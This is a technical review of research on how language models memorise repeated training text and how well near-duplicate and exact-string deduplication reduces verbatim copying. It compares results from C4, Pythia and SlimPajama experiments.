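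Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more one-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only part of training. If all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. If they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the same copies were spread throughout. The reason can be seen in versions of the models saved during training, where memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

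Models forget less of their earlier training text when further training includes some of it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, a model trained on the Common Pile corpus, before and after further training on a mixture that was one-third Common Pile. When given the beginnings of Common Pile documents, the model produced a copied run of at least 50 tokens in 13.6% of its outputs before the further training and 11.4% after it.

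Deduplication with LSH does not account for training order. Even when it leaves one document in each of two clusters, the model is more likely to memorise a document that comes near the end of training than one that comes earlier.

### What a single copy can leave behind

Perfect deduplication would leave one copy of every passage. The amount that models memorise from a single copy therefore limits what deduplication can achieve.

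Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models they studied rarely memorised text that appeared only once, but they expected much larger models to memorise many passages repeated just a handful of times. When Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on three of the inserted test sets rose for questions that had appeared just once with their answers. This is only weak evidence about exact copying, because choosing or producing a short answer is far easier than reproducing a long passage.

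*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) focuses on passages that appear once. The researchers used Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models with public training data and many saved versions. They started from deduplicated corpora and repeated their analysis after removing passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another passage. They also left out highly repetitive text, such as lists of numbers. In each test, they gave the model 32 tokens and counted the token edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real ones.

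The models had memorised only a small fraction of these passages, but those tended to stay memorised even though they didn't appear again in thousands of further training steps. Some passages seemed absent from one saved version of a model and reappeared in a later one. Duan and colleagues could recover such passages from the earlier version by making 200 sets of small random changes to its parameters and keeping the best result. Sampling 200 answers at each of four randomness settings, without changing the parameters, didn't reliably work. A test of the finished model can therefore miss text that the model still stores.

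This persistence is compatible with the fading that Wei and colleagues observed, because they report averages over many inserted texts, and an average can fall while a few passages persist.

These passages were also probably not all unique. Two of the examples that Duan and colleagues print look like stock wording. One is a blogger's disclaimer about product claims, and the other is an automatic reply in Spanish, from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, that directs people to a Spanish-language channel. One later version of the model completes the reply with an instruction to type a "join" command, which the original doesn't contain. That instruction most likely came from another version of the reply elsewhere in the corpus.

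If so, the model learned the passage from fuzzy duplicates, which a search for exact runs of 30 tokens can miss. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also found signs of this in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The endings of memorised passages shared far more eight-token runs with the rest of that dataset than the endings of comparable passages that the model had not memorised. Some passages that seem to have been memorised from a single copy may therefore have been learned from repetition that was not counted.

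How much deduplication can reduce memorisation also depends heavily on how a developer measures it. In an invented example, a corpus has a billion different passages, of which 1% have exactly ten copies and the rest have one. If prompting extracts half of the passages with ten copies and 1% of those with one, it extracts 5 million repeated passages and 9.9 million others. Perfect deduplication would reduce the total from 14.9 million to 10 million, a fall of about a third. But suppose the developer instead measures how much copied text the model writes without a prompt, and a passage with ten copies comes out 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. The same deduplication would then reduce the amount of copied text by about 91%.

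## Do models trained on deduplicated text reproduce less of it?

In the best-known experiment, deduplication with LSH cut copying by up to a factor of ten, but it made hardly any difference in a later and larger set of models. The models in the two projects were trained for different numbers of passes over the remaining text, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Three versions of one corpus

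Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The first used the original C4. The second used C4 with near-duplicate documents removed, using LSH with 450 bands of 20 rows and a verification step. The third used C4 with repeated runs of at least 50 tokens removed, using a search for exact strings. Each model went through its corpus about twice, so the first two trained equally often on a document that had no duplicates.

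The table shows how much of each model's unprompted output belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens.

| Training corpus | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed with LSH | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplicating with LSH reduced copying by a factor of 10 after one pass through the training data, but only by a factor of 6 after two. For exact-string removal, the factors were 14 and 9. The factors fell because the second pass increased copying in both deduplicated models and reduced it in the model trained on the original text. That reduction is odd, since Kandpal and colleagues found that extra passes increase copying, but it could be chance because there was only one training run per corpus.

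The LSH tool achieved this while removing very little text. It flagged 3.04% of the training documents as near-duplicates. The corpus shrank by slightly more, from 364.87 million documents to 350.48 million (3.9%), but lost only 2% of its tokens. The average deleted document therefore had about 250 tokens, roughly half the C4 average.

Deleting 2% of the text can remove 90% of the copying if most of the copying comes from heavily repeated documents. About an eighth of the deletions came from the 1.8 million clusters that were pairs, which lost one document each. The rest came from larger clusters. The ordinary model's output fits this explanation. The copied passages that Lee and colleagues print include a contractor's advertisement that occurs 5,497 times in C4 and one for holiday lodges that occurs 571 times. But they also include a list of Indian cities that occurs only once, which no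 deduplication tool would have removed.

The two methods removed much of the same text. Of the documents that LSH deleted, 77% also contained a 50-token run that the exact search found elsewhere. This overlap may be why the results are so similar. It also makes it hard to tell how much LSH would add for a developer who already removes exact strings, because none of the three models was trained on text that had gone through both methods.

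The deduplicated models predicted unseen web text about as well as the ordinary model, so they don't seem to copy less simply because they are worse at predicting text. They did clearly worse only on test documents that had near-duplicates in the original training data. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller, 110-million-parameter models, which they trained three times on each corpus. This makes it more likely that the drop in copying is real, although the copying tests used only one model per corpus.

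### Prompts taken from real documents

In a second test, Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of real documents and again measured the share of output tokens that belonged to copied runs. These are the results after one pass, and the second pass changed them little.

| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | LSH | Exact strings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
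| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Test document with duplicates in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Test document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

LSH again cut copying from documents with duplicates about tenfold, but it made no difference for training documents without duplicates. This is expected, because LSH leaves those documents in the corpus and both models trained on them equally often. The lack of difference also shows that LSH did not simply make the model copy less in general. Exact-string removal, however, halved copying from these documents, perhaps because some of them shared passages with other pages.

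The model trained on text deduplicated with LSH still copied eight times as much when the prompt came from a document with duplicates as when it came from one without. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be necessary. LSH may well have missed some copies, but duplicated documents are often templates, which are easy to predict, so part of the gap might remain even if the corpus held only one copy of each.

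In the last row, about 0.2% of the output was copied text even though the prompts came from documents with no counterpart in the training data. The LSH model's unprompted rate after one pass was about the same, at 0.189%. LSH therefore seems to have reduced unprompted copying to roughly the rate at which the ordinary model copies when the prompt steers it away from duplicated text.

### Two more tests of the same models

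Two other teams also found that deduplication reduces copying, but both tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so all three papers rely on the same training runs. If the model trained without deduplication happened to be unusually prone to copying, all three would overstate the effect of deduplication.

Carlini and colleagues grouped passages by how often they occurred in the original C4 and tested whether each model could complete them exactly. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, the ordinary model completed 3.6%, while the model trained after exact-string removal completed 1.2%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a result for exact-string removal rather than LSH.

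Carlini and colleagues found that neither deduplication method helped for passages with more than about 100 copies, and passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer. This is surprising, because these passages had the most copies to remove. The researchers suspect that the tools missed some. Any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect, and text that counts as a copy under one reasonable definition may not count under another. When a passage has so many copies, those left after deduplication may be enough for the model to memorise it.

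Another possible explanation is that some heavily repeated passages are so easy to predict that a model can complete them without having memorised them. An example is the whitespace that the same researchers found in C4 when they tested T5. Testing a model that had never trained on C4 would help separate the two explanations, as testing GPT-2 did for the Pile.

The finding need not conflict with the tenfold drop for prompts from duplicated documents either, because the two tests sampled different text. Lee and colleagues took their prompts from documents their own tools had flagged as duplicates, which is the text deduplication removes best. Carlini and colleagues selected repeated strings wherever they occurred. Like the wedding sentence, such a string may appear in pages that have little else in common, and LSH would leave those pages in place.

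Kandpal and colleagues compared the ordinary model with the one trained after exact duplicate strings were removed, so they did not test LSH either. They generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each model and counted the distinct 400-character sequences that came from the training data. The count fell from 1,427,212 to 68,090, a factor of about 21. This is a larger drop than Lee and colleagues found for the same pair of models, but Kandpal and colleagues counted only longer copied runs, and counted each sequence once however often the model produced it.

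They also tested whether an attacker could pick out the copied sequences from the rest of a model's output. Two of their three methods worked less well on the deduplicated model, with AUCs that fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The best method compares the model's predictions with those of another language model, and its AUC only fell from 0.88 to 0.87. An attacker using that method could recognise copied text almost as easily after deduplication, although the deduplicated model copied far less.

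### The Pythia models

In the largest comparison, *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, and the other on a copy that the researchers deduplicated with MinHash and LSH at a similarity threshold of 0.87. Deduplication removed roughly a third of the text and left 207 billion tokens. The Pile lost so much more than C4 partly because its creators deliberately included some sources several times.

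Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave models the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the full corpus did so for 1.62% of the sequences. Deduplication removed a third of the corpus, but the models trained on the remaining text memorised only a slightly smaller share.

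Even this small drop may overstate the benefit of deduplication, because each model's share is measured on its own training corpus. A memorised passage with ten copies counts ten times in the ordinary corpus but only once after deduplication. The share would therefore fall even if both models had memorised the same passages.

Two later tests found no drop in copying. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted four Pythia models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and measured how much of the output belonged to copied runs of 50 tokens.

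| Model size | Ordinary Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 0.578% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.548% | 0.596% |

The deduplicated models copied slightly more at both sizes. They also produced about 3% more distinct 50-token sequences, so the higher rates did not come only from repeating the same few passages.

The most recent test, in *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), used 500 Pile documents that contain an email address or telephone number. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary text reproduced the address or number for 12.8% of the documents, and the same-sized model trained on deduplicated text did so for 14.0%. These figures exclude cases in which the model gave the same answer to an unrelated prompt. The difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to detect a benefit from deduplication of a few percentage points.

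### Why Pythia gained so little

One likely reason is the number of passes over the training data. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the deduplicated models went through their smaller corpus about one and a half times. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues suggest that this may have offset the benefit of deduplication. The extra half-pass did not repeat the training sequences exactly, because the same documents could be divided into sequences differently, as *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out.

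The effect of deduplication depends on how many copies a document had. The full Pile is 334 billion tokens long with Pythia's tokenizer, so the ordinary models completed about 0.9 of a pass through it. The table gives the average number of times each model trained on a document. These averages are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that deduplication left exactly one copy.

| Copies in the original Pile | Ordinary model | Deduplicated model |
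|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.45 |

Deduplication should greatly reduce reproduction of documents that had ten copies, but the deduplicated model made about 60% more passes over each document that had only one copy. If the relationship that Kandpal and colleagues found between passes and unprompted output holds here, the deduplicated model would reproduce unrepeated text about twice as often as the ordinary one. This is a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model, but it shows how deduplication could fail to reduce the total amount of reproduced text. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each model the same number of passes rather than the same number of tokens.

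Extra passes probably don't explain everything. When a model writes with little or no prompt, much of the text it copies should be heavily repeated in its training data, so removing duplicates should have reduced the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured. The rates did not fall, which suggests that many repeated passages survived deduplication. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that some did. For each deduplicated Pythia model they studied, the researchers selected 32 memorised passages whose endings still occur more than five times in the deduplicated Pile.

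Comparing Pythia's checkpoints at 207 billion tokens would be a fairer test and would need no new training. By then, a deduplicated model had gone through its corpus once, while the ordinary model of the same size had covered about 62% of the Pile. This would remove the deduplicated model's extra half-pass, although the ordinary model would not yet have reached every document.

The amount of text available to a developer partly determines whether their own model would behave more like Pythia or the C4 models, since a developer with plenty can replace the deleted copies with new documents instead of making extra passes. Some developers also repeat text on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, cites the C4 work to argue that near-deduplication lowers the risk of memorisation. But it describes the most important benefit as controllable upsampling, or choosing which documents the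 model trains on more than once. Each document repeated this way loses some of the protection that deduplication gave it.

### Larger and newer models

Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models whose developers had deduplicated a corpus that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. This seems to show that deduplication has a huge benefit in larger models, but the OPT corpus also left out parts of the Pile and added text from many other sources. The researchers had no access to the corpus, so they could not tell whether careful preparation or a slightly different selection of text was responsible.

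No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a controlled comparison of memorisation in the same model trained with and without fuzzy deduplication. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, survey 120 papers, and a later update extended their search to December 2025. The only training experiment they describe when discussing deduplication as a remedy is the one on C4.

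Some recent work comes close to testing deduplication with LSH. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) includes a training set deduplicated by deleting email headers that contained repeated addresses, not by comparing documents with LSH. The experiment by Wei and colleagues shows what would happen if a tool cut a passage from 16 copies to one. But the researchers set the numbers of copies themselves, so their results don't account for the copies that a real tool would miss.

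The tenfold figure for LSH comes from one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, which are very small by 2026 standards. Larger models memorise text from fewer copies, so the copies that LSH leaves in the training data could cause more memorisation in a current model. The figure also counts all copied text alike, including the advertisements that made up most of the copied passages Lee and colleagues examined.

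Lee and colleagues conclude that the exact method of deduplication matters less than doing it stringently, but their results support this only in part. Although two stringent methods gave similar results on C4, the researchers trained models with only one LSH setting, so they did not test how much more text models would copy at a weaker one. Pythia used a different threshold, but its corpus and number of passes also differed, so comparing the two projects cannot isolate the threshold's effect.

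## Which repeated passages does document matching miss, and are they still memorised?

Because LSH compares whole documents, it will normally keep all 1,000 copies of a licence notice that appears on 1,000 unrelated pages. It can also miss a copy of an entire document if someone has changed scattered words. Models memorise text repeated in either way, though an altered copy adds less to memorisation than an exact one.

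### Shared passages in different documents

Suppose two documents have N shingles each and share a fraction f of them. They have fN shingles in common, and 2N − fN shingles occur in at least one of the two, so

s = f / (2 − f).

Two pages that share half their shingles have a Jaccard similarity, s, of only one third, and they must share 89% for s to reach 0.8. Two 1,000-token pages with one 100-token passage in common share 96 of 1,896 five-token shingles, so s is about 0.05. With 20 bands of five rows, the pair has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of matching.

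Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these pages would be a poor remedy, because for each repeated passage of 100 tokens, the tool would also delete 900 tokens that occur nowhere else.

Differences in length also lower s. If a 300-token press release appears in full on a 3,000-token page, the two documents share 296 of 2,996 shingles, and s is about 0.1. Even when one document contains all of another, s can reach 0.8 only if the longer document is at most about 25% longer.

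Shilov and colleagues measured how much repetition of this kind survives in SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens. Its makers started from a larger corpus, RedPajama, and removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, using shingles of length 13. This deleted 49.6% of the data. Shilov and colleagues searched the remaining text for exact repeats of 100-token sequences.

| Occurrences in SlimPajama | Number of 100-token sequences |
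|---|---|
| At least 100 | over 50 million |
| At least 1,000 | over 700,000 |
| At least 10,000 | over 30,000 |

The 700,000 sequences probably come from far fewer separate passages. A 300-token notice contains 201 overlapping sequences of 100 tokens. If every repeated passage were 300 tokens long and the search counted each overlap, there would be about 3,500 passages. The counts also include trivial text, such as long runs of spaces.

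Even so, 1,000 occurrences is far more than the 256 that made membership inference almost perfect when Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens. SlimPajama is only a quarter larger than that corpus, so even a one-billion-parameter model trained on it once would probably memorise many of these passages. This inference combines two studies, because Shilov and colleagues counted the repeats but did not train a model on SlimPajama.

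### How a few changed words lower the similarity

In a 100-token text, four well-spaced token replacements change 20 of the 96 five-token shingles. The original and the altered copy share 76 of the 116 distinct shingles that occur in either, so their Jaccard similarity, s, is 0.66. With 13-token shingles, the same replacements change 52 of 88 shingles, leaving 36 shared out of 140, and s falls to 0.26. The edit similarity of the two texts is 0.96 in both cases, and a reader would barely notice the difference.

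Long documents are just as sensitive when the changes are scattered throughout. If each token has a probability p of being different, a shingle of k tokens survives with probability (1 − p)^k. To keep s at 0.8 or above, at least 89% of the shingles have to survive. That allows about one changed token in 43 with five-token shingles, and about one in 110 with 13-token shingles. A template that inserts a different town or product name into every other sentence would exceed both limits.

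The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If someone rewrites the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token page, the page loses about 5% of its five-token shingles, and s is about 0.9. If the 50 changed tokens are spread evenly over the page instead, it loses about 25% of its shingles, and s falls to about 0.6.

When one token in ten differs at random between two documents, their Jaccard similarity s is about 0.42 with five-token shingles and 0.15 with 13-token shingles. Their edit similarity is still 0.9, so they would pass the verification step that Lee and colleagues used, but LSH would rarely select them for verification.

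### How much an altered copy adds to memorisation

Altered copies are harmful only if models memorise from them as well as from exact copies. Shilov and colleagues tested this using the exact-duplicate equivalent, ρ, which is the effect of one altered copy on memorisation as a fraction of the effect of one exact copy. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy adds as much to memorisation as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 means that it adds nothing.

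The researchers used Llama-2 7B to write 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared ten times in one book, once in its original form and nine times with changes. The researchers then trained an existing language model on the books for one pass. Finally, they tested how well membership inference, using only the original wording, could tell the inserted passages from the ones they had left out.

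To interpret the result, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies of each passage and recorded the AUC each time. They could then look up the number of exact copies, ν, that gave the same AUC as the altered set. One of the ten copies was exact anyway, so the other nine account for ν − 1, and

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9.

In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, replacing ten tokens in each altered copy gave the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. Over five runs, ρ averaged 0.65.

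The first two rows of the table cover four models, from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI. The other rows cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to each 100-token copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
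| 20 evenly spaced tokens removed | 0.38 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Two copies of a passage, each with a tenth of its tokens replaced, add more to memorisation than one exact copy. A copy with 20 evenly spaced tokens removed shares at most four consecutive tokens with the original, yet has more than a third of the effect of an exact copy.

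Part of the effect comes from the separate pieces. When Shilov and colleagues scattered the 20-token pieces independently through the training data, ρ was still 0.48. ρ was much higher when the pieces stayed in order with random tokens between them, so the model must also have learned how the pieces connect. They suggest that the model learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they did not test this.

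Reordering tokens weakens the effect more than inserting them does, but doesn't remove it. When the researchers shuffled ten-token pieces until half of all token pairs had changed order, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when they scattered the same pieces independently.

The values of ρ were stable across different learning rates and three membership inference methods. With 20 tokens replaced, all three methods gave a ρ between 0.45 and 0.46. GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B gave similar results, while the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, had a slightly higher ρ.

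These experiments differ from the training of a large model in several ways. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers took models that had already finished their main training and trained them further on only 8.8 million tokens, so ten copies of a passage made up a far larger share of the data than they would in a web corpus. The experiments also did not test whether ρ stays the same when a passage has thousands of altered copies.

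ρ measures detection rather than copying. Even after training on ten exact copies of each inserted passage, GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced only five of the 100 passages exactly when given their first 50 tokens. The researchers therefore scored how closely each continuation resembled the original, using BLEU, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.06 after one exact copy, 0.31 after ten, and 0.17 when nine of the ten copies had ten tokens replaced.

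The altered copies thus produced about 45% of the gain in BLEU that exact copies did. This percentage is not another estimate of ρ, because the researchers did not measure BLEU for every intermediate number of exact copies. It confirms that altered copies affect what a model writes, but gives little information about how often they lead to word-for-word copying.

### How common altered copies are

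Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama for altered copies of 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. They counted a passage as an altered copy if at most 50 token edits would turn it into the original. To save time, they scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up the results.

In addition to its 1,000 exact copies, each sequence had on average about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ only in the name and a few details. Others were nearly identical excerpts from books and software licences with small differences in formatting.

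These numbers come from heavily repeated text, which the researchers chose because they did not expect a random sequence to have many altered copies. But sequences with fewer exact copies showed a similar pattern. For those with about 100 exact copies, the search found ten times as many copies when it allowed up to 20 edits.

The researchers then repeated the training experiment with altered copies from SlimPajama instead of artificial ones. The value of ρ was 0.71 for copies within ten edits of the original and 0.32 for copies 41 to 50 edits away. Real alterations therefore seem to have much the same effect as artificial ones.

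If an altered copy within 14 edits has a ρ of at least 0.6, then 4,000 of them contribute at least as much to memorisation as 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the number of exact copies in the corpus. This is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from a result for nine altered copies to thousands. The altered copies may also make little practical difference while the exact ones remain, because a passage with 1,000 exact copies is probably memorised anyway. They matter more once a developer has removed the exact copies and expects the problem to be gone.

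### Wording or meaning?

A paraphrase or translation repeats a text's meaning in different words. If these counted as copies, even a perfect search for similar wording would leave many copies in the data.

In the experiments by Shilov and colleagues, wording mattered much more than meaning. When they replaced ten tokens with random ones, ρ was 0.54, and it rose only to 0.65 when the replacements fitted the sentence. Copies with 15 random replacements, which badly distort the meaning, still had a ρ of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases.

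The paraphrases that kept the most original wording also added the most to memorisation. Llama-3-8B's paraphrases kept about eight of the original's four-token runs on average and had a ρ of 0.13, while GPT-4o's kept about 29 and had a ρ of 0.34.

However, shared runs may not be the only factor. Copies with 25 random replacements shared about 33 four-token runs with the original, slightly more than GPT-4o's paraphrases did, but their ρ was lower, at 0.29. This small difference may arise because the paraphrases preserve meaning, although the two sets of texts also differ in other ways.

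Kazdan and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion for larger models. For 1,000 web documents, they compared each original's gradient (the adjustments that training on the text would make to a model's parameters) with the gradients of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In small models, the gradients reflected surface features such as language and capital letters. In more capable models, a document and its translation produced more similar gradients than two unrelated documents did.

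Kazdan and colleagues also found that texts with similar meanings become more common as a corpus grows. They represented the meaning of each of 192 million documents as a list of numbers and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of more than about ten million documents, the neighbours were closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. A developer with a large model and a large corpus therefore has more texts that repeat one another's meaning, and a model better able to recognise that repetition.

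The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Similar gradients mean that a model learns some of the same things from two texts, perhaps facts or a subject's vocabulary. They don't show that training on a French translation makes the model more likely to reproduce the English original word for word. Kazdan and colleagues did not measure verbatim memorisation, only how well the models in their training runs predicted text. They also used exact repeats in those runs in place of texts with similar meanings, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise the similarity.

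The difference in model size leaves some doubt. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their small models and short training may have understated the role of meaning in memorisation. Repeating their paraphrase test on a much larger model would resolve this doubt. For now, the evidence favours removing text with similar wording if the aim is to prevent exact copying.

### Completing passages that are no longer in the corpus

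A more direct test is to delete a passage from the training data and check whether a new model trained without it can still produce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

The researchers trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers removed every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

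The researchers chose a few of these sequences at random, searched the training data for similar passages, and found near-identical versions every time. Many of the sequences they print come from templates. Two are pages on the same genealogy site about the surnames Newland and Mienert-Barth, with almost identical text apart from the name. If the Newland passage were deleted, a model could still learn everything but the name from the pages for the other surnames, and the prompt supplies the name.

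This result supports the findings on ρ by testing exact output. The test is also harsher than deduplication, which would have left one exact copy of each passage in the corpus. But the endings were only 25 tokens long, so some of the 40% may be predictable rather than memorised.

Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters to see how much the completions depended on similar passages. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. The model trained after this filtering completed only about 1% of the memorised sequences. The ones it completed were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model could continue without memorising them.

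*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none appeared verbatim in its training data. The corpus and the amount of training both differed from the earlier experiment, so the higher figure does not mean the model memorised more from similar passages.

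Liu and colleagues then tried to teach models a text using only altered copies of it. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article, and generated 2,000 altered versions of each. Fewer than 1,000 versions were usually enough for a model to learn the text. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete a text exactly from versions in which half the tokens were random. Larger models generally did better.

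If ρ is between 0.13 and 0.19 for half-replaced copies, 1,000 of them would be equivalent to 130 to 190 exact copies, so this success is not surprising. But it involved fine-tuning on versions designed to teach the text, and web pages rarely vary in ways so well suited to that purpose.

Separate pieces worked much less well. Most models failed to reproduce the text when each version contained only 25-token pieces of it surrounded by random tokens. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that even scattered 20-token pieces made a passage considerably easier to detect. Scattered quotations may therefore help reveal that a model has trained on a text without allowing anyone to extract all of it. This comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different models and amounts of repetition.

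### Removing passages instead of documents

Developers can remove repeated passages from inside documents. The usual tool is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. This puts identical passages next to each other, so the computer only has to compare neighbours. Lee and colleagues used this method for their exact-string model, with a minimum match of 50 tokens.

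An exact-string search finds the licence notice on 1,000 different pages, but it can miss copies in which a few tokens have changed. Replacing one token in a 100-token passage always leaves an unchanged run of at least 50 tokens, but replacing two can leave no run longer than 33. A shorter minimum match length catches more altered copies but also deletes more ordinary text.

The table shows this trade-off. The second column is calculated. The third gives the ρ values that Shilov and colleagues measured for GPT-Neo 1.3B with replacements at random positions. The last gives the share of the corpus that Liu and colleagues lost when they filtered it against their memorised sequences.

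| Minimum match | Replacements that can hide a 100-token passage | ρ of such a copy | Text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | between 0.78 and 0.91 | 0.05% |
| 20 tokens | 5 | 0.78 | 0.6% |
| 10 tokens | 10 | 0.65 | 1.6% |
| 5 tokens | 20 | 0.45 | 31% |

Filtering out repeated runs of five tokens removes far more text than filtering out runs of ten, because many five-token runs are ordinary phrases. At ten tokens the amount removed appears modest, but a copy that escapes the filter can still contribute about two thirds as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

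These losses are also smaller than those from deduplicating a whole corpus. Liu and colleagues compared the corpus only with passages that a model had memorised, whereas a deduplication tool compares every passage with every other. In C4, 7.18% of tokens lie inside repeated 50-token runs. A tool that kept one copy of each run would delete less than that, but still far more than 0.05%.

Shilov and colleagues estimated how many altered copies would remain in SlimPajama after deduplication. For a sequence with 1,000 exact copies, a 50-token search would leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits and about 6,000 within 30. A 20-token search would leave thousands of copies that are more heavily altered, with a ρ of at least 0.2. These estimates are probably too high, because Shilov and colleagues counted a copy as removed only if it shared a long enough run with the original sequence, while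 a real tool would also remove some copies because they match one another.

Removing passages can also damage the documents that remain. If a tool cuts a quotation out of an article, the sentences around it may no longer make sense, and the model trains on the damaged text. Deleting whole documents avoids this.

Another option is to compare passages by similarity instead of searching for exact strings. *Alignment* means finding the stretches of two texts that correspond to each other. Classical alignment methods allow for changed, missing and added words, but *FindMyText* (2026), a paper on finding texts in web corpora, points out that they are too slow for large collections. The number of steps typically grows with the product of the two texts' lengths, so comparing two 1,000-token pages takes about a million steps.

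Searching 5% of SlimPajama for altered copies of 300 sequences took 80 processors 96 hours, even though the program skipped most of the detailed comparisons. A deduplication tool would have to check billions of sequences against the whole corpus.

MinHash and LSH can reduce this work if applied to passages instead of documents. But passages can start and end anywhere, so a 1,000-token text contains 500,500 of them, and the number grows with the square of the text's length. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) describes a method that stores one entry for a whole group of overlapping passages, which works because extending a passage by one token usually leaves its MinHash unchanged.

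*Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) used such groups to search training corpora for passages similar to a model's output. *LSHAlign* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to find every pair of similar passages in two texts, by grouping passages that have the same LSH signature. Its expected running time, excluding the time needed to list the matches, is proportional to the combined length of the texts.

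Comparing passages in this way finds text shared by otherwise different documents. The 100-token passage that gave two pages a similarity of 0.05 has a similarity of 1 with its own copy. Altered passages are still hard to match because each change affects several shingles. With five-token shingles, ten evenly spaced replacements in 100 tokens lower s to about 0.32.

Shorter shingles would help, but they create other problems. If each token is its own shingle and no token occurs twice, the same ten replacements leave s at 90/110, or 0.82. But unrelated English passages share many common words too. Single tokens also ignore order, so a shuffled passage looks identical to the original. Shilov and colleagues compared several measures and found that the number of token edits followed ρ well for replacement, insertion and shuffling. Similarity based on 13-token shingles was close to zero for many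 altered copies that still contributed to memorisation.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much text developers would lose by removing similar passages from an entire corpus, or how much less their models would memorise. The articles on French communes suggest that the loss could be serious. They share most of their wording, but each gives the name and details of a different place. A tool that kept only one of these passages would remove thousands of repetitions of the template, along with facts that may appear nowhere else in the corpus.

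## At which band and row settings does the benefit disappear?

No published study appears to have measured the band and row settings at which the benefit disappears. Testing this directly would mean deduplicating one corpus at several settings, training a model on each version and comparing how much training text each model reproduces verbatim. Without such a test, any cut-off has to come from calculation.

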